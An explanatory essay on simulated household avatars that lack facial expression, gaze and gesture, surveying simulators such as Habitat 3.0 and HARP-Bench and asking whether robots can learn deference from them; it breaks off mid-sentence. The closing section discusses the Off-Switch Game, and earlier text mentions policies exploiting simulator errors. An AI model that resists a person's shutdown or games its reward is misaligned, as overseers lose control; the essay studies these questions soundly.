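# Simulated household humans without facial expression, gaze or gesture, and what robots can learn from them about deference

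## What is a simulated household human, and what would it mean for a robot to defer to one?

A simulated household human is an animated figure in a computer model of a home. It walks between rooms and picks up and puts down objects while a simulated robot works around it. Researchers use such figures to train and test home robots before the robots work around real people. In *Habitat 3.0*, Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) call the figures avatars and keep the word "human" for real people. Either a program controls the avatar or a real person does, with a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset.

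In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of how robots move from simulation to the real world, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) write that simulators typically reduce people to simplified agents with preset motion patterns and basic reactions to the robot. Real people at home do much more, often without speaking, and a robot may have to give way in response.

A robot is tidying a living room one evening. It has taken the cups to the kitchen, and it will next clear a spread of old photographs from the low table and then vacuum. The resident walks in, sighs, turns away from the robot and sinks into a chair without a word. Nobody has told the robot to stop or blocked its way, but most people tidying that room would at least look up.

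They would look up because of the cues. The sigh, the turn and the drop into the chair are all cues, meaning visible or audible nonverbal behaviours that carry information about a person's state. Each belongs to a channel, which is a type of cue that a simulator can produce. The sigh is nonspeech sound, the turn is body direction, and the drop is posture. *Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026), a study of a social robot that responds to nonverbal behaviour, similarly sorts such behaviour into units like distance, body orientation and head movement, and deliberately keeps to what an observer can see without guessing at emotions. Because the resident has turned away, the robot probably can't see their face, so it has to rely mostly on sound, direction and posture.

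The hidden state behind the cues is the part of the situation that the robot cannot observe directly. In the evening scene, the hidden states that matter are annoyance, tiredness and a change of plan. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes cues from states in its household tests for vision-language models (AI models that take in images as well as text). In one group of tests, a simulated resident shows at least two nonverbal cues but never names the state behind them, which may be exhaustion, anger or dissatisfaction. The robot's first response must suit that state. It must also not invent a cause for the state, which is a sensible condition because a sigh gives little evidence of why somebody sighed.

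### How a robot learns in simulation

A robot learning by trial and error in a real living room might repeatedly run a vacuum cleaner beside an annoyed person before it learned not to. Puig and colleagues give safety, cost and limits of scale as reasons to avoid training with real people, and add that real trials are hard to standardise. Scale may be the decisive reason. A hundred thousand evenings with one resident would take about 274 years, whereas modern simulators, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, can run thousands of robots at once and faster than real time. A simulated evening can also be restarted from exactly the same position.

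The method is usually reinforcement learning. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) describes its deep-learning form as trial and error, using feedback from the environment to search for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. At each step the policy receives an observation, such as a depth image or the distance to a person, and outputs an action, such as a wheel speed. The simulator then computes the result and returns a numerical reward. Over many rounds, training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high total reward more likely.

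Aljalbout and colleagues write the goal as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R\big(s_t, \pi(b_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ is the reward, $s_t$ is the full state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, and $b_t$ is the robot's belief about that state, based on past observations and actions. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

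The reward depends on the state $s_t$, while the policy has only $b_t$. A programmer can write "annoyed" into a simulated resident's state and make the reward depend on it, but the robot still has to work from whatever reaches its sensors. The reward can also leave out what the resident wants. Suppose the programmer awards one point for every object put away and deducts ten for a collision. A robot trained on this reward will learn to clear the photographs quickly and steer around the chair, whether or not the resident wanted the photographs cleared.

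### What counts as deference

A robot defers when it pauses, yields space, asks, withdraws or drops a task because the person present would prefer it. In the living room, pausing means holding still with a photograph in the gripper. To yield space, the robot moves out of the path between the door and the chair and continues working at the far end of the room. Asking might be one short question about whether to leave the table for tonight. If the robot withdraws, it leaves the room but keeps the job on its list, whereas dropping the task means removing it from the list. The consequences of deferring by mistake range from a few seconds lost to a pause to an untidy room when the robot drops the task.

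The word "because" matters in that definition. If two evenings differ only in the resident's state and in the cues that go with it, a deferring robot acts differently on each. A robot that freezes whenever anybody walks in acts the same on both, even though it will look considerate on one of them.

Deference is close to an older idea, interruptibility. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) defines low interruptibility as a person's desire not to be disturbed, and reports an experiment in which a robot estimated people's interruptibility before interrupting them at work. The robot interrupted less often and at better moments, and participants rated it as more considerate, but they did not get significantly more done. Part of the benefit of deference may therefore be in how people feel about the robot, which a count of finished tasks would not measure. Interruptibility is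 also narrower than deference, because it concerns when to approach someone, and the robot in the living room is already doing a job.

Collision avoidance can look like deference. A robot that brakes to avoid hitting a resident would brake in the same way for a dog or a rolling suitcase. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) treats safety and comfort as separate principles, and defines comfort as the absence of annoyance and stress. A resident sitting three metres from a vacuum cleaner is in no danger but may still badly want it to stop. Puig and colleagues' robot learned to back up and make way for an avatar in narrow spaces, which looks like yielding. But its task was to follow the avatar at a distance of one to two metres, and a collision ended the trial, so the need to keep its distance and avoid collisions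 is enough to explain this behaviour.

Deference also differs from obeying a spoken command. If the resident says "leave the vacuuming, please", the robot needs to understand the sentence and stop. *Invisible Strings* (2026), a study of what robot designers can learn from puppetry, separates explicit communication, such as language and deliberate gesture, from implicit communication, such as body language and breath, which people mostly produce without thinking. A sigh is usually implicit, and the resident may not have meant it for the robot. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) makes a related distinction in its questionnaires. People rate "the robot followed my command" after a gesture, and in a different scenario they rate whether the robot slowed down and stopped to let them pass.

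Current models handle the spoken case fairly well. Kim and colleagues tested whether a robot changes course when somebody corrects or withdraws a request, for instance by saying that they no longer drink what the robot has just picked up. This was one of the models' three best skills, each with a mean pass rate of about 88%. In most of their examples of this skill, the person makes the correction in words. They also report that models missed implicit social cues, the harder part of the evening scene.

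Politeness overlaps with deference more than the other two do. *Exploratory evaluation of politeness in human-robot interaction* (2021), a study of assistive robots for the home, adopts the linguist Robin Lakoff's account of politeness as a system for limiting the conflict that is always possible when people interact. Francis and colleagues divide politeness into physical politeness, such as not cutting people off, and communicative politeness, such as saying "excuse me". Physical politeness overlaps with yielding space. But a robot that says "excuse me" as it reaches past the resident for the photographs is being polite without deferring, and it could defer by leaving the room without saying anything.

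A robot that defers will sometimes score badly on the usual tests. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) observes that researchers evaluate household robots' planning models mainly on task completion and efficiency. By those measures, a robot that stops tidying to defer to a resident has failed, regardless of what the resident thought of its decision.

### Three states and three responses

The same sigh, turn and slump could come from any of the three hidden states, and the robot should do something different in each case.

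If the robot's whirring and fetching annoy the resident, it should withdraw and finish another time. Asking what is wrong would put one more demand on someone it has already annoyed. If a telephone call caused the annoyance, withdrawing is less relevant but does little harm.

A tired resident may well be glad of the tidying but have no energy to deal with it. The robot should yield space by keeping clear of the chair, continue quietly with the photographs and put off the vacuuming. If it dropped the task, it would leave the work to someone too tired to do it that evening.

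The resident has changed plans and decided to sort the photographs tonight. Quiet tidying is now the worst choice, because the robot would be clearing away the things the resident wants. It should stop, ask whether to leave the table as it is, and skip that part of the job if the answer is yes.

| Hidden state | What the resident would prefer | Fitting response | A response that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
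| Annoyance at the robot | To be rid of the noise and movement | Withdraw, finish later | Asking what is wrong |
| Tiredness | A tidy room and no effort | Yield space, work quietly, postpone the vacuuming | Dropping the task |
| Change of plan | The photographs left where they are | Ask, then drop that job | Tidying on quietly |

These pairings are judgements about one scene, and a particular resident might disagree with them. Some annoyed people would rather the robot asked. Han and colleagues built their test around household moments like this, in which several actions are defensible. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman crouches crying, and the robot can mop the floor or attend to her. In another, which is close to the evening scene, a robot is clearing out a storage area while its owner has stopped over a box of mementos. Kim and colleagues instead designed each episode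 to have one appropriate outcome, and they concede that this simplifies situations with several good answers.

The best response is different in each of the three cases, and the argument relies only on that difference. A robot that could reliably detect that something is wrong, but not what, would get the same signal in all three. If the cases were equally common, any single response from the table would suit the resident about one time in three.

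Pausing for a few seconds is probably a good habit for the robot, but it only postpones the choice. A motionless robot beside the chair is still in an annoyed person's way, and it leaves a tired person's room as it was.

A better objection is that the robot could always ask. One question would separate the three cases more reliably than any reading of posture, and before a job that is hard to undo, the robot should surely ask. But questions are a burden to the resident, especially one who is tired or annoyed. The definitions in *LUDIUS* support both speaking up and holding back. When a resident with a bowed head and downcast eyes gives in on a travel plan, the model answer is to remark that the resident looks disappointed and offer to talk. But when somebody in conversation gives two closing cues, such as a parting remark and turning away, the robot should reply briefly or stay silent. The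 resident in the chair has sighed, which invites a response, and has turned away, which discourages one. A robot that can tell the states apart at least some of the time can ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

### The gap between simulated and real homes

What a robot learns with avatars has to carry over to a real house, where the robot usually performs worse. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues separate its cause, a difference between the two environments, from its effect, which they measure as $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the expected total discounted reward of policy $\pi$. The causes include differences in how things move and what the sensors pick up, and a policy may also do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. The gap is considerable even for ordinary handling of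 objects. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of manipulation tests for a robot arm, every policy succeeded more often in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One cause was that the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the robot knocked it out of place more easily.

People widen the gap between simulation and reality, because they are part of the environment too. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to scratch a person's forearm, then tested it on 12 volunteers. In simulation it reached 92% of the target points, whether or not the arm moved. With real people it reached 79% when they kept still and 63% when they moved the arm partway through. The training had included no moving humans. The comparison between simulation and reality is a little rough, because the simulated test counted a miss of up to two centimetres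 as a success and the volunteers chose how far to move. But the robot, task and scoring were the same for the still and moving volunteers, whose results differed by 16 percentage points. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a robot that helps people stand up. The policy trained in simulation did not reliably raise the robot's arms high enough, so the researchers retrained it on about six and a half minutes of real demonstrations before it assisted a person.

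Those experiments concern where a body is and how it moves. In the living room, the mismatch could have two other sources. First, a tired resident may slump, while an avatar whose state is set to "tired" may sit down as it always does, so the robot's sensors would pick up different things in the real and simulated homes. Second, people respond to what the robot does. When Puig and colleagues let 30 volunteers control the avatar, the volunteers adapted to the robot more than the programmed partners had, and sometimes moved aside to let it pass. Every trial succeeded, partly because the people deferred to the robot.

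## What do today's simulated people show a robot, and what do they leave out?

The people in today's household simulators walk, carry objects and open drawers, and in some they also sit on sofas or brush their teeth. Their movements depend on the task and hardly at all on mood. *LUDIUS* is a partial exception, because its residents may bow their heads or turn away. But it consists of tests for vision-language models, so it doesn't provide a place to practise for a robot that learns by trial and error.

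A robot can miss a cue because the avatar never produces it or because the robot's observations leave it out. An animator can fix the first problem, and whoever chooses the policy's inputs can fix the second. Fixing one doesn't help if the other remains.

### The avatars of Habitat 3.0

Habitat 3.0 deserves the closest look because later projects build their own simulated people on it. Its avatars were an advance over those in the earlier simulator iGibson 2.0, where, according to Puig and colleagues, people were rigid bodies that moved along preset tracks. A Habitat avatar has a jointed skeleton covered by a skin, both taken from SMPL-X, a widely used mathematical model of the human body. A list of 109 numbers sets the avatar's pose by rotating the joints of its body, hands and face, and a second list of ten numbers sets its body shape. Habitat stores 12 ready-made bodies, four male, four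 female and four neutral.

While the simulation runs, the skin follows the skeleton by linear blend skinning, a standard technique in computer graphics:

$$v_i' = \sum_k w_{ik}\, T_k\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the resting position of one point on the skin, $T_k$ is the movement of bone $k$, and the weight $w_{ik}$ sets how closely the point follows that bone. A point near the elbow follows the upper arm and the forearm about equally. The formula has no term for skin that muscles move while the bone stays still, as when somebody frowns and the skin between the brows draws together.

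Animators usually handle such changes with blendshapes, which are adjustable deformations of the skin. SMPL-X uses them to correct the skin as the pose changes. Puig and colleagues computed the blendshapes in advance and held them constant, which saves time but, as they acknowledge, reduces visual fidelity somewhat. An avatar with constant blendshapes could not start frowning when the vacuum cleaner comes on, although it could have a permanent frown.

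The face joints could in principle turn the eyes or open the mouth, but nothing in the files that Habitat distributes with its avatars suggests that anything moves them. The accompanying notes list nothing for the face. Each avatar's motion file holds a 130-frame walking clip, one standing pose taken from that clip, and a grid of 48 reaching poses for each hand.

To move the avatar, a path planner picks a series of points on the floor. The avatar turns stiffly on the spot to face the next point, then repeats a walking clip until it arrives. To pick something up, it blends between stored reaching poses until its hand meets the object, which then sticks to the hand.

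The resident from the evening scene could therefore walk into the living room but could not sit down, because the supplied files contain no sitting pose. The resident could turn away from the robot, but a Habitat avatar turns before every leg of a walk, so a robot trained with it would correctly learn that a turn indicates where the person is going next.

Puig and colleagues point out that the SMPL-X format accepts a wide range of other motions, including motion-capture recordings and the output of motion-generating models, so the format does not impose these limits. Someone would still have to choose a motion, such as a slump, and add it to the simulation.

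### What gets through to the robot

Even if an animator gave a simulated person a frown, the policy in Habitat's social navigation task would not detect it. In this task, the robot has to find and follow a person. The policy receives a depth image from a camera on the robot's arm, a yes/no signal for whether a person is in the frame, and the person's distance and direction. Lowered brows move by a few millimetres, almost certainly too little to stand out in a depth image from across a room. The other inputs are the same whether the person is smiling or scowling.

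A depth camera pointed the right way could detect a slump, because a person sitting with their head dropped forward has a different outline from one sitting upright. The policy cannot detect a sigh because it receives no sound.

The robot also always receives the person's distance and direction, even before it has found them, and this information would be available in few real homes. When Puig and colleagues removed this input, the robot became much worse at finding people. Removing the arm camera made it collide more often and follow less well. These inputs suit the task of following someone around a house, which does not require the robot to know how that person feels.

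In Habitat's other task, social rearrangement, a robot and an avatar put two objects in their places. The robot gets depth images from its cameras, the positions and movements of its body, and again the avatar's distance and direction. Puig and colleagues state that it has no access to the avatar's actions, intentions or complete state. That restriction is realistic, but a real person's body would supply some of the missing information.

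They also retrained the rearrangement policy with colour images instead of depth images, and its performance did not drop. The avatars' faces showed nothing more in colour than in depth, so this comparison could not have shown whether colour would help a robot around real people.

The simulated partners differ only in what they do with the objects. In the most varied of the scripted training groups, a partner might move the first object, the second, both or neither. Even limited variety seems to help. Robots trained with one unvarying scripted partner completed about 50% of tasks with a mixed set of mostly unfamiliar partners, against roughly 70% for robots trained with two or more kinds. The 50% average has a spread of 39 percentage points either way, probably because these robots coped well with some partners and badly with others. A person who moves neither object might be tired or annoyed,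 or might have decided to leave the room as it was, but the robot would see the same behavior in each case.

An avatar controlled by a real person still lacks facial expression, gaze and gesture. Puig and colleagues' 30 volunteers used a keyboard and mouse to move the avatar around the house and have it pick things up. The robot could not hear a volunteer sigh. A volunteer could show impatience by stopping or walking off, but the robot would have had to distinguish that from someone looking for the right key on the keyboard.

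### Larger libraries of movement

Avatars in newer platforms can do much more. *Virtual Community* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates neighbourhoods of people and robots, indoors and out. Its avatars also have SMPL-X skeletons, and they draw on more than 2,000 motion clips from Mixamo, an online library of character animations. These motions include walking, handling objects and getting into vehicles.

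Some of these avatars have detailed faces, which the researchers generated from synthetic photographs. The detail makes the people easier to tell apart, but it doesn't mean their faces can move. Each avatar's pose is a list of 162 numbers, alongside its position and orientation. The list is probably three rotation numbers for each of 54 joints, in which case it doesn't include the separate settings that would raise a brow or tighten a lip.

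In *Virtual Community*, an assistant helps people by following them to carry their things home, delivering objects and finding objects. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measure success, time taken and, for carrying, how well the assistant keeps up with the person. An assistant could do well on all of these measures without looking at anyone's face.

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the avatar's behaviour change what the robot should do. Its 37 task variants put a robot arm at a table with an animated person. Depending on the variant, the person may hint at the goal by holding out an object, do part of the job, pick up something the robot needs, or do unrelated work nearby. The avatars can idle, walk, inspect objects, pick them up, put them down and open drawers. Their movements come from Mixamo and from AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture recordings.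 The robot receives colour and depth images along with a written instruction, so it would have a fair chance of detecting a posture and, at this short range, perhaps a facial expression.

The benchmark compares two hand-written controllers. Both know where the objects are and how to grasp them. One also knows the avatar's pose, when each of the avatar's actions starts and ends, and what the robot should do next as a result. This controller succeeded in 99% of trials, and the other in 48%. On three of the interruption tasks (sorting objects, filling a cabinet and stacking bowls), the success rates were 100% and zero. These figures overstate what a robot would gain just from watching the person, because the better-informed controller is also told its next goal. They still show that a robot can handle objects well and fail because it doesn't know what the person is doing.

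Policies that had to work from camera images did far worse, and the best of the four succeeded in only 19% of trials. But most failures came from trouble handling objects and recovering from mistakes, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well the policies interpreted people's behavior. In a small real-world study, training on the benchmark's demonstrations helped when a person did part of the job but not when a person interrupted.

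*HARP-Bench* comes closer to showing the change of plan than the other two hidden states in the evening scene, tiredness and annoyance. A resident who has decided to sort the photographs may pick them up, and an avatar can do that with the movements already in its library. Tiredness and annoyance are harder to show this way because neither gives the avatar a particular object to pick up.

### Personality in the text and personality in the body

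Other projects give simulated people much richer inner lives by having a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, write each person's character and plan their days. A person's character can then affect what they do, but it may not affect how they move. One could test this by recording two avatars with opposite personalities doing the same task. If nobody could tell the recordings apart, the personalities described in the text would not be visible in the avatars' movements.

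*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in connecting text to a simulated body. Its simulated people live in Habitat 3.0, and each has a job, habits, preferences and scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extroversion and neuroticism. At the start of each simulated hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., a language model proposes an intention, such as leisure, and breaks it into tasks, such as watching television on the sofa. The robot sees video frames of the first task and, in one version, also gets a written description. It must then infer which other tasks the person intends to do and help with those.

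The researchers describe the avatars' movements as expressive whole-body motion. They use recordings from two motion collections, AMASS and Motion-X, so the avatars can do far more than the 130-frame walk. For an activity such as sitting on a sofa, the language model describes a motion that matches the task, so personality enters mainly through the choice of task. One person starts the day reading and another cleaning, but no separate step makes an irritable person sit down differently from a calm one.

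Ma and colleagues tested whether their ten simulated people could be told apart. A trained classifier identified the right person 99.5% of the time from their intentions and 83% of the time from their tasks, compared with 10% for guessing. Human participants matched a profile to the right one of three behaviour descriptions 76% of the time. These are good results, but both tests used lists of what the simulated people did over whole days, so they show only that personality can be recognised from a daily schedule.

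A robot is also unlikely to learn the three hidden states from a timetable. If it watches somebody for a week, it has a reasonable chance of noticing conscientiousness, which lasts for years, but it may miss annoyance at a vacuum cleaner that lasts only ten minutes. The robot in *COOPERA* does hear what the person thought of its help, but only in a conversation at the end of the day. If it irritated the person at ten in the morning, it would find out at nine in the evening and would have to work out which of the day's actions had caused the irritation. Six real people later took the place of the language model, but they typed their choices, so they gave the robot no bodily cues either. *PACT* (2026), which studies when a robot should ask questions, uses *COOPERA*'s method of building simulated people.

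Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ProPerSim*, leave the robot's body out altogether and simulate a home assistant that makes suggestions. Their simulated user has one of 32 personalities and an internal state that covers memory, plans and emotions. The emotions help determine what the user does next. But at each step the assistant chooses its suggestion $R_t$ by the rule

$$R_t = \mathcal{A}_\theta\big(A_t,\, S_t^{(a)}\big)$$

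where $A_t$ is the user's current action and $S_t^{(a)}$ is what the assistant has accumulated about the user so far. The action is an entry like "washing face and brushing teeth", and typically lasts 10 to 30 minutes. A sigh is over in two seconds. If the user spends two evenings resting in the same armchair, contented on one and exasperated on the other, the assistant receives the same $A_t$ on both. It could tell the evenings apart only if something earlier in the day had differed.

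*ProPerSim*, however, has a user who minds being bothered, which most of the robot simulators lack. After each suggestion the user awards up to four points, one each for personal preference, frequency, timing, and a combined item on communication and safety. In one example, the assistant recommends a book while the user is enjoying an espresso. The book and the timing are both fine, but the user has already had too many suggestions, so the assistant gets three points. The assistant may also decide to say nothing. Its average score rose over time from 2.2 to 3.3. Kim, Choi and colleagues had graduate students check the user's ratings, and they found about 91% reasonable.

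So the assistant learned some restraint from scores alone. It could learn that this user dislikes frequent suggestions, or prefers them after breakfast. A household robot should learn such preferences too, but learning them is different from noticing that tonight is an exception to them.

The same pattern appears in work that generates training data in bulk. *Realistic Synthetic Household Data Generation at Scale* (Singh, Idrees and Dauhajre, 2026) uses language models to produce furnished 3D homes, daily schedules for the people in them, and conversations between those people and a robot. A person's character influences all of these, so somebody who works from home gets an office. When Singh and colleagues changed a person's age, tidiness or sleep pattern, the effects on the generated data were medium to large (0.51 to 1.12 standard deviations). Sleep is the closest that any of these projects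 comes to tiredness, and it shows up in what people do and what their homes contain.

A simulator can also put the person's state into words. *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) simulates a household entirely in text. If a robot asks for help and the person is unavailable, the person replies with something like "Sorry, I'm busy right now", or stays silent. Availability can change during a task, which is realistic and rare among these simulators. But the robot finds out that it shouldn't have interrupted only after it has done so.

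The table covers both questions for each platform. The last column shows which cues from the evening scene would reach the robot if somebody added them to the avatar without changing the robot's inputs.

| Platform | What the simulated person expresses | What the robot or assistant receives | Added cues that could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat 3.0, Puig and colleagues | Walking, turning, standing, reaching | Depth images, the person's distance and direction, and in one task a yes/no person detector | The slump, roughly |
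| Virtual Community, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | Walking, handling objects, entering vehicles, a daily schedule | A set of observations specific to robots | Depends on the sensors chosen |
| HARP-Bench, Zhou, Zong and colleagues | Offering, inspecting and placing objects, opening drawers, working nearby | Colour and depth images, the robot's own state, a written instruction | The slump and the turn |
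| COOPERA, Ma and colleagues | A routine shaped by personality, with motions matched to tasks | Video frames of the first task, sometimes a description, feedback at the end of the day | The slump and the turn, if they fall within the first task |
| ProPerSim, Kim, Choi and colleagues | A daily schedule and ratings of suggestions | The user's current action and past ratings | None |
| Synthetic household data, Singh and colleagues | Schedules, conversations, furnished rooms | Generated records for training household devices | None, unless someone describes them in words |

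None of the inputs listed in the last column includes sound from the person's body, so a robot could learn of a sigh only if somebody wrote it down.

### Why the signals are missing

Speed is the obvious explanation for leaving out facial expression, gaze and gesture, since reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of simulated steps. Puig and colleagues' simulator runs a robot and an avatar together at 136 frames per second in a single home, or at a total of 1,190 across 16 homes running side by side on one graphics processor. With a second robot in place of the avatar, the speeds are 150 and 1,345, so using an avatar slows the simulator by about a tenth. At the 16-home rates, a hundred million frames take a little over 23 hours with an avatar and a little under 21 with a second robot.

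The need for speed explains the missing faces better than the missing postures. Puig and colleagues attribute the avatar's slowdown mainly to its large number of joints, and they found that removing the skin or the motion-capture data made no notable difference to speed. A recorded slump would be one more clip in a file that already holds a walk, so it should add almost no computation while the simulation runs. A changing face would add more, because the simulator would have to recalculate the skin during the run, a step that they cut. Even then, it would need to recalculate only the skin of the face, and only when a robot is near enough to see it.

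How researchers score robots probably matters more. *ACE-Data-0* (2026), which describes a method of recording human activity for robot learning, notes that robot benchmarks for long tasks often emphasise final success. Habitat's rearrangement task, for example, measures whether both objects reach their places and how many steps the person and robot need compared with the person working alone. If the person alone needs 1,000 steps and the pair needs 500, the efficiency is 200%. Suppose the robot notices that the person is tired and waits, which adds 250 steps. The efficiency falls to 133%, and the score doesn't record that the person was glad of the quiet.

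Given such a score, a designer has little reason to animate tiredness, because the robot would gain nothing by noticing it and training would teach the policy to ignore it. *HARP-Bench* adds safety measures, which are useful because the policy with the most successes was not the one that collided least or kept the greatest distance. But they all measure contact or closeness, such as the share of time the robot spends within ten centimetres of the person, so they would not change if the robot annoyed a resident from three metres away.

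The motion libraries are a third reason, though perhaps a weaker one than they seem. Recordings of walking and reaching are plentiful, and designers take what their tasks require. Zhou, Zong and colleagues mention that professional actors performed the Mixamo animations, and an actor can presumably play a tired person. Habitat's walk is a short stretch of one AMASS recording. The shortage may therefore come as much from what designers have selected, labelled and connected to a simulated person's state as from what has been recorded. A clip of a slow walk can't help teach deference until the simulator plays it more often when the person is tired.

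Researchers also want every robot to face the same test, so Zhou, Zong and colleagues script their avatars' actions. They acknowledge that scripts miss much of the variety of real behaviour and the way people keep adapting to a robot. A designer could script moods too. A sigh at a fixed moment would be as easy to script as a reach for a bowl, and just as repeatable. Moods improvised by a language model would add variety that is hard to control.

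## Can a robot learn deference if the signals are never shown?

A robot can learn some deference from avatars that never sigh, slump or frown. It can learn to ask before acting, for example, or to leave an object alone once somebody has picked it up. But it cannot learn from those avatars what to do about a sigh. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A policy can depend only on what it observes.
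2. A cue that never appears in training gives the policy no reason to respond to it.
3. Any suitable response to that cue in a real home must therefore come from somewhere else.

### Testing the three steps

Step 1 is close to true by definition, as long as "what it observes" includes what the robot remembers. A robot with a memory might notice that the resident came home at 10 p.m. instead of 6, and learn that people who come home late usually want quiet. It would then respond to tiredness without any cue from the resident's body. But it could learn this in simulation only if the simulated residents sometimes came home late and wanted quiet afterwards.

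For step 2, imagine two policies that differ only in what they do when somebody sighs. Policy A carries on and policy B stops. In a simulator where nobody sighs, they take the same actions on every simulated evening and collect the same reward:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_A) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi_B)$$

Suppose policy A ignores a resident's expressions, gaze and gestures, while policy B uses them to decide when to defer. In a simulator that never shows these signals, both policies behave the same way and earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning gives no reason to choose B. In a real home they would behave differently, and the resident would probably prefer B.

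A robot that never encountered a slumped person in training will still do something when it meets one, because its neural network produces an action for any depth image. It might steer around the person as if they were furniture, or it might stop. Stopping would look considerate, but training would not have taught the robot to stop for a slumped person, and it might also stop for a heap of blankets.

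*Robots Ask the Way* (2026) extends Habitat 3.0 to homes with several simulated people, who steer around others using a standard collision-avoidance method. If everyone always made room, the robot would have little reason to learn to yield. The researchers therefore gave each person a 25% chance of ignoring the robot for a whole episode, so that some of them would walk into it. The robot can detect from its depth images that someone is heading straight for it, so it can learn to yield to that person. It can't learn why the person didn't move aside, because the simulator gives them no reason.

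Step 3 leaves open where else a response might come from. The robot could keep learning after somebody buys it, since real residents show annoyance, for example by sighing. But a resident who sighed at the robot twice a week would give it only about a hundred examples a year, and many of those would come after the robot had already spoiled the resident's evening. Puig and colleagues' navigation policy kept improving for about 200 million simulated steps. A robot that learned at home would have far fewer examples, so it would need to know a good deal about people already.

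### How much is a cue worth?

The argument shows that something is missing from the training, but the loss may be small if the robot can find out what the resident wants in other ways. The following example illustrates how large the loss might be. Its numbers are invented, and it simplifies the three hidden states to whether the resident wants the robot there.

Suppose the robot is unwelcome on one evening in five. If it continues working, it earns 1 point when it is welcome and loses 3 when it is not. Stopping earns nothing. Asking loses 0.3 points because it bothers the resident, but the robot learns whether it is welcome and continues or stops accordingly.

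Without any cue, the robot's two sensible policies earn on average

$$\text{always continue: } 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-3) = 0.2$$

$$\text{always ask: } 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 - 0.3 = 0.5$$

Now suppose the resident sometimes gives a cue, such as a sigh. The cue appears on 70% of the evenings when the robot is unwelcome (a hit rate of 0.7) and on 10% of the evenings when the robot is welcome (a false-alarm rate of 0.1). Combining these rates with the chance of each kind of evening gives the probabilities of four cases.

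| | Cue appears | No cue |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is welcome | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Robot is unwelcome | 0.14 | 0.06 |

A robot that continues unless the cue appears earns 1 point in the 0.72 case and loses 3 in the 0.06 case:

$$0.72 \times 1 + 0.06 \times (-3) = 0.54$$

If it asks when the cue appears instead of stopping, it also earns the point on the evenings when the cue was a false alarm. It pays for a question on 22% of evenings:

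$$0.54 + 0.08 \times 1 - 0.22 \times 0.3 = 0.554$$

The cue therefore raises the average of a robot that cannot ask from 0.2 to 0.54, a gain of 0.34. It adds only 0.054 for a robot that can ask, because that robot already averaged 0.5 by asking every time.

The same figures give a rule for when to ask. Let $p$ be the chance that the robot is unwelcome, given everything it has observed. Continuing earns $1 - 4p$ on average and asking earns $0.7 - p$, so the robot should continue when $p$ is below 0.1, stop when it is above 0.7, and ask in between. After the cue, $p$ is 0.14/0.22, or about 0.64, so the robot should ask. Without the cue, $p$ is 0.06/0.78, or about 0.08, so it should continue. Once the robot can ask, most of the cue's benefit is that the robot can skip the question on evenings without the cue.

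This explains why a weaker cue can be worthless. With a hit rate of $h$ and the same false-alarm rate, asking only when the cue appears earns

$$0.72 - 0.6(1-h) + 0.08 - 0.3(0.2h + 0.08) = 0.176 + 0.54h$$

which equals 0.5 when $h$ is 0.6. At that hit rate, the robot is unwelcome on exactly 10% of the evenings without a cue. If the hit rate is any lower, the lack of a cue is not reassuring enough for the robot to skip the question, so it should ask every evening and the cue makes no difference. A robot that cannot ask can use much poorer cues. It gains something as long as the hit rate is above about 0.13.

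The result also depends on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is less than about 0.23 points, the original cue gains the robot nothing, because it may as well always ask. If the penalty is 0.6 points or more, always asking is no better than always continuing, and the cue again gains the robot the full 0.34 points. If an unwelcome robot lost 1 point instead of 3, the cue would gain only 0.06 points for a robot that could not ask.

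### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

The calculation is similar to a well-known model in AI safety. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot has any reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth $U_a$ to the person, but doesn't know whether $U_a$ is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

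The robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U_a)\, U_a\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. A rational person allows it exactly when it is good for them. In that case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot has no special rule about obedience. It waits because the person's decision is useful information about what the person wants.

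In the living-room example, a rational resident with a switch would stop the robot on the 20% of evenings when it was unwelcome. The robot would earn 0.8 by waiting and 0.2 by going ahead, so $\Delta$ is 0.6. A sigh works like a faulty switch. If the robot stops whenever the resident sighs, then the resident in effect lets it continue 90% of the time when it is welcome and 30% of the time when it is not:

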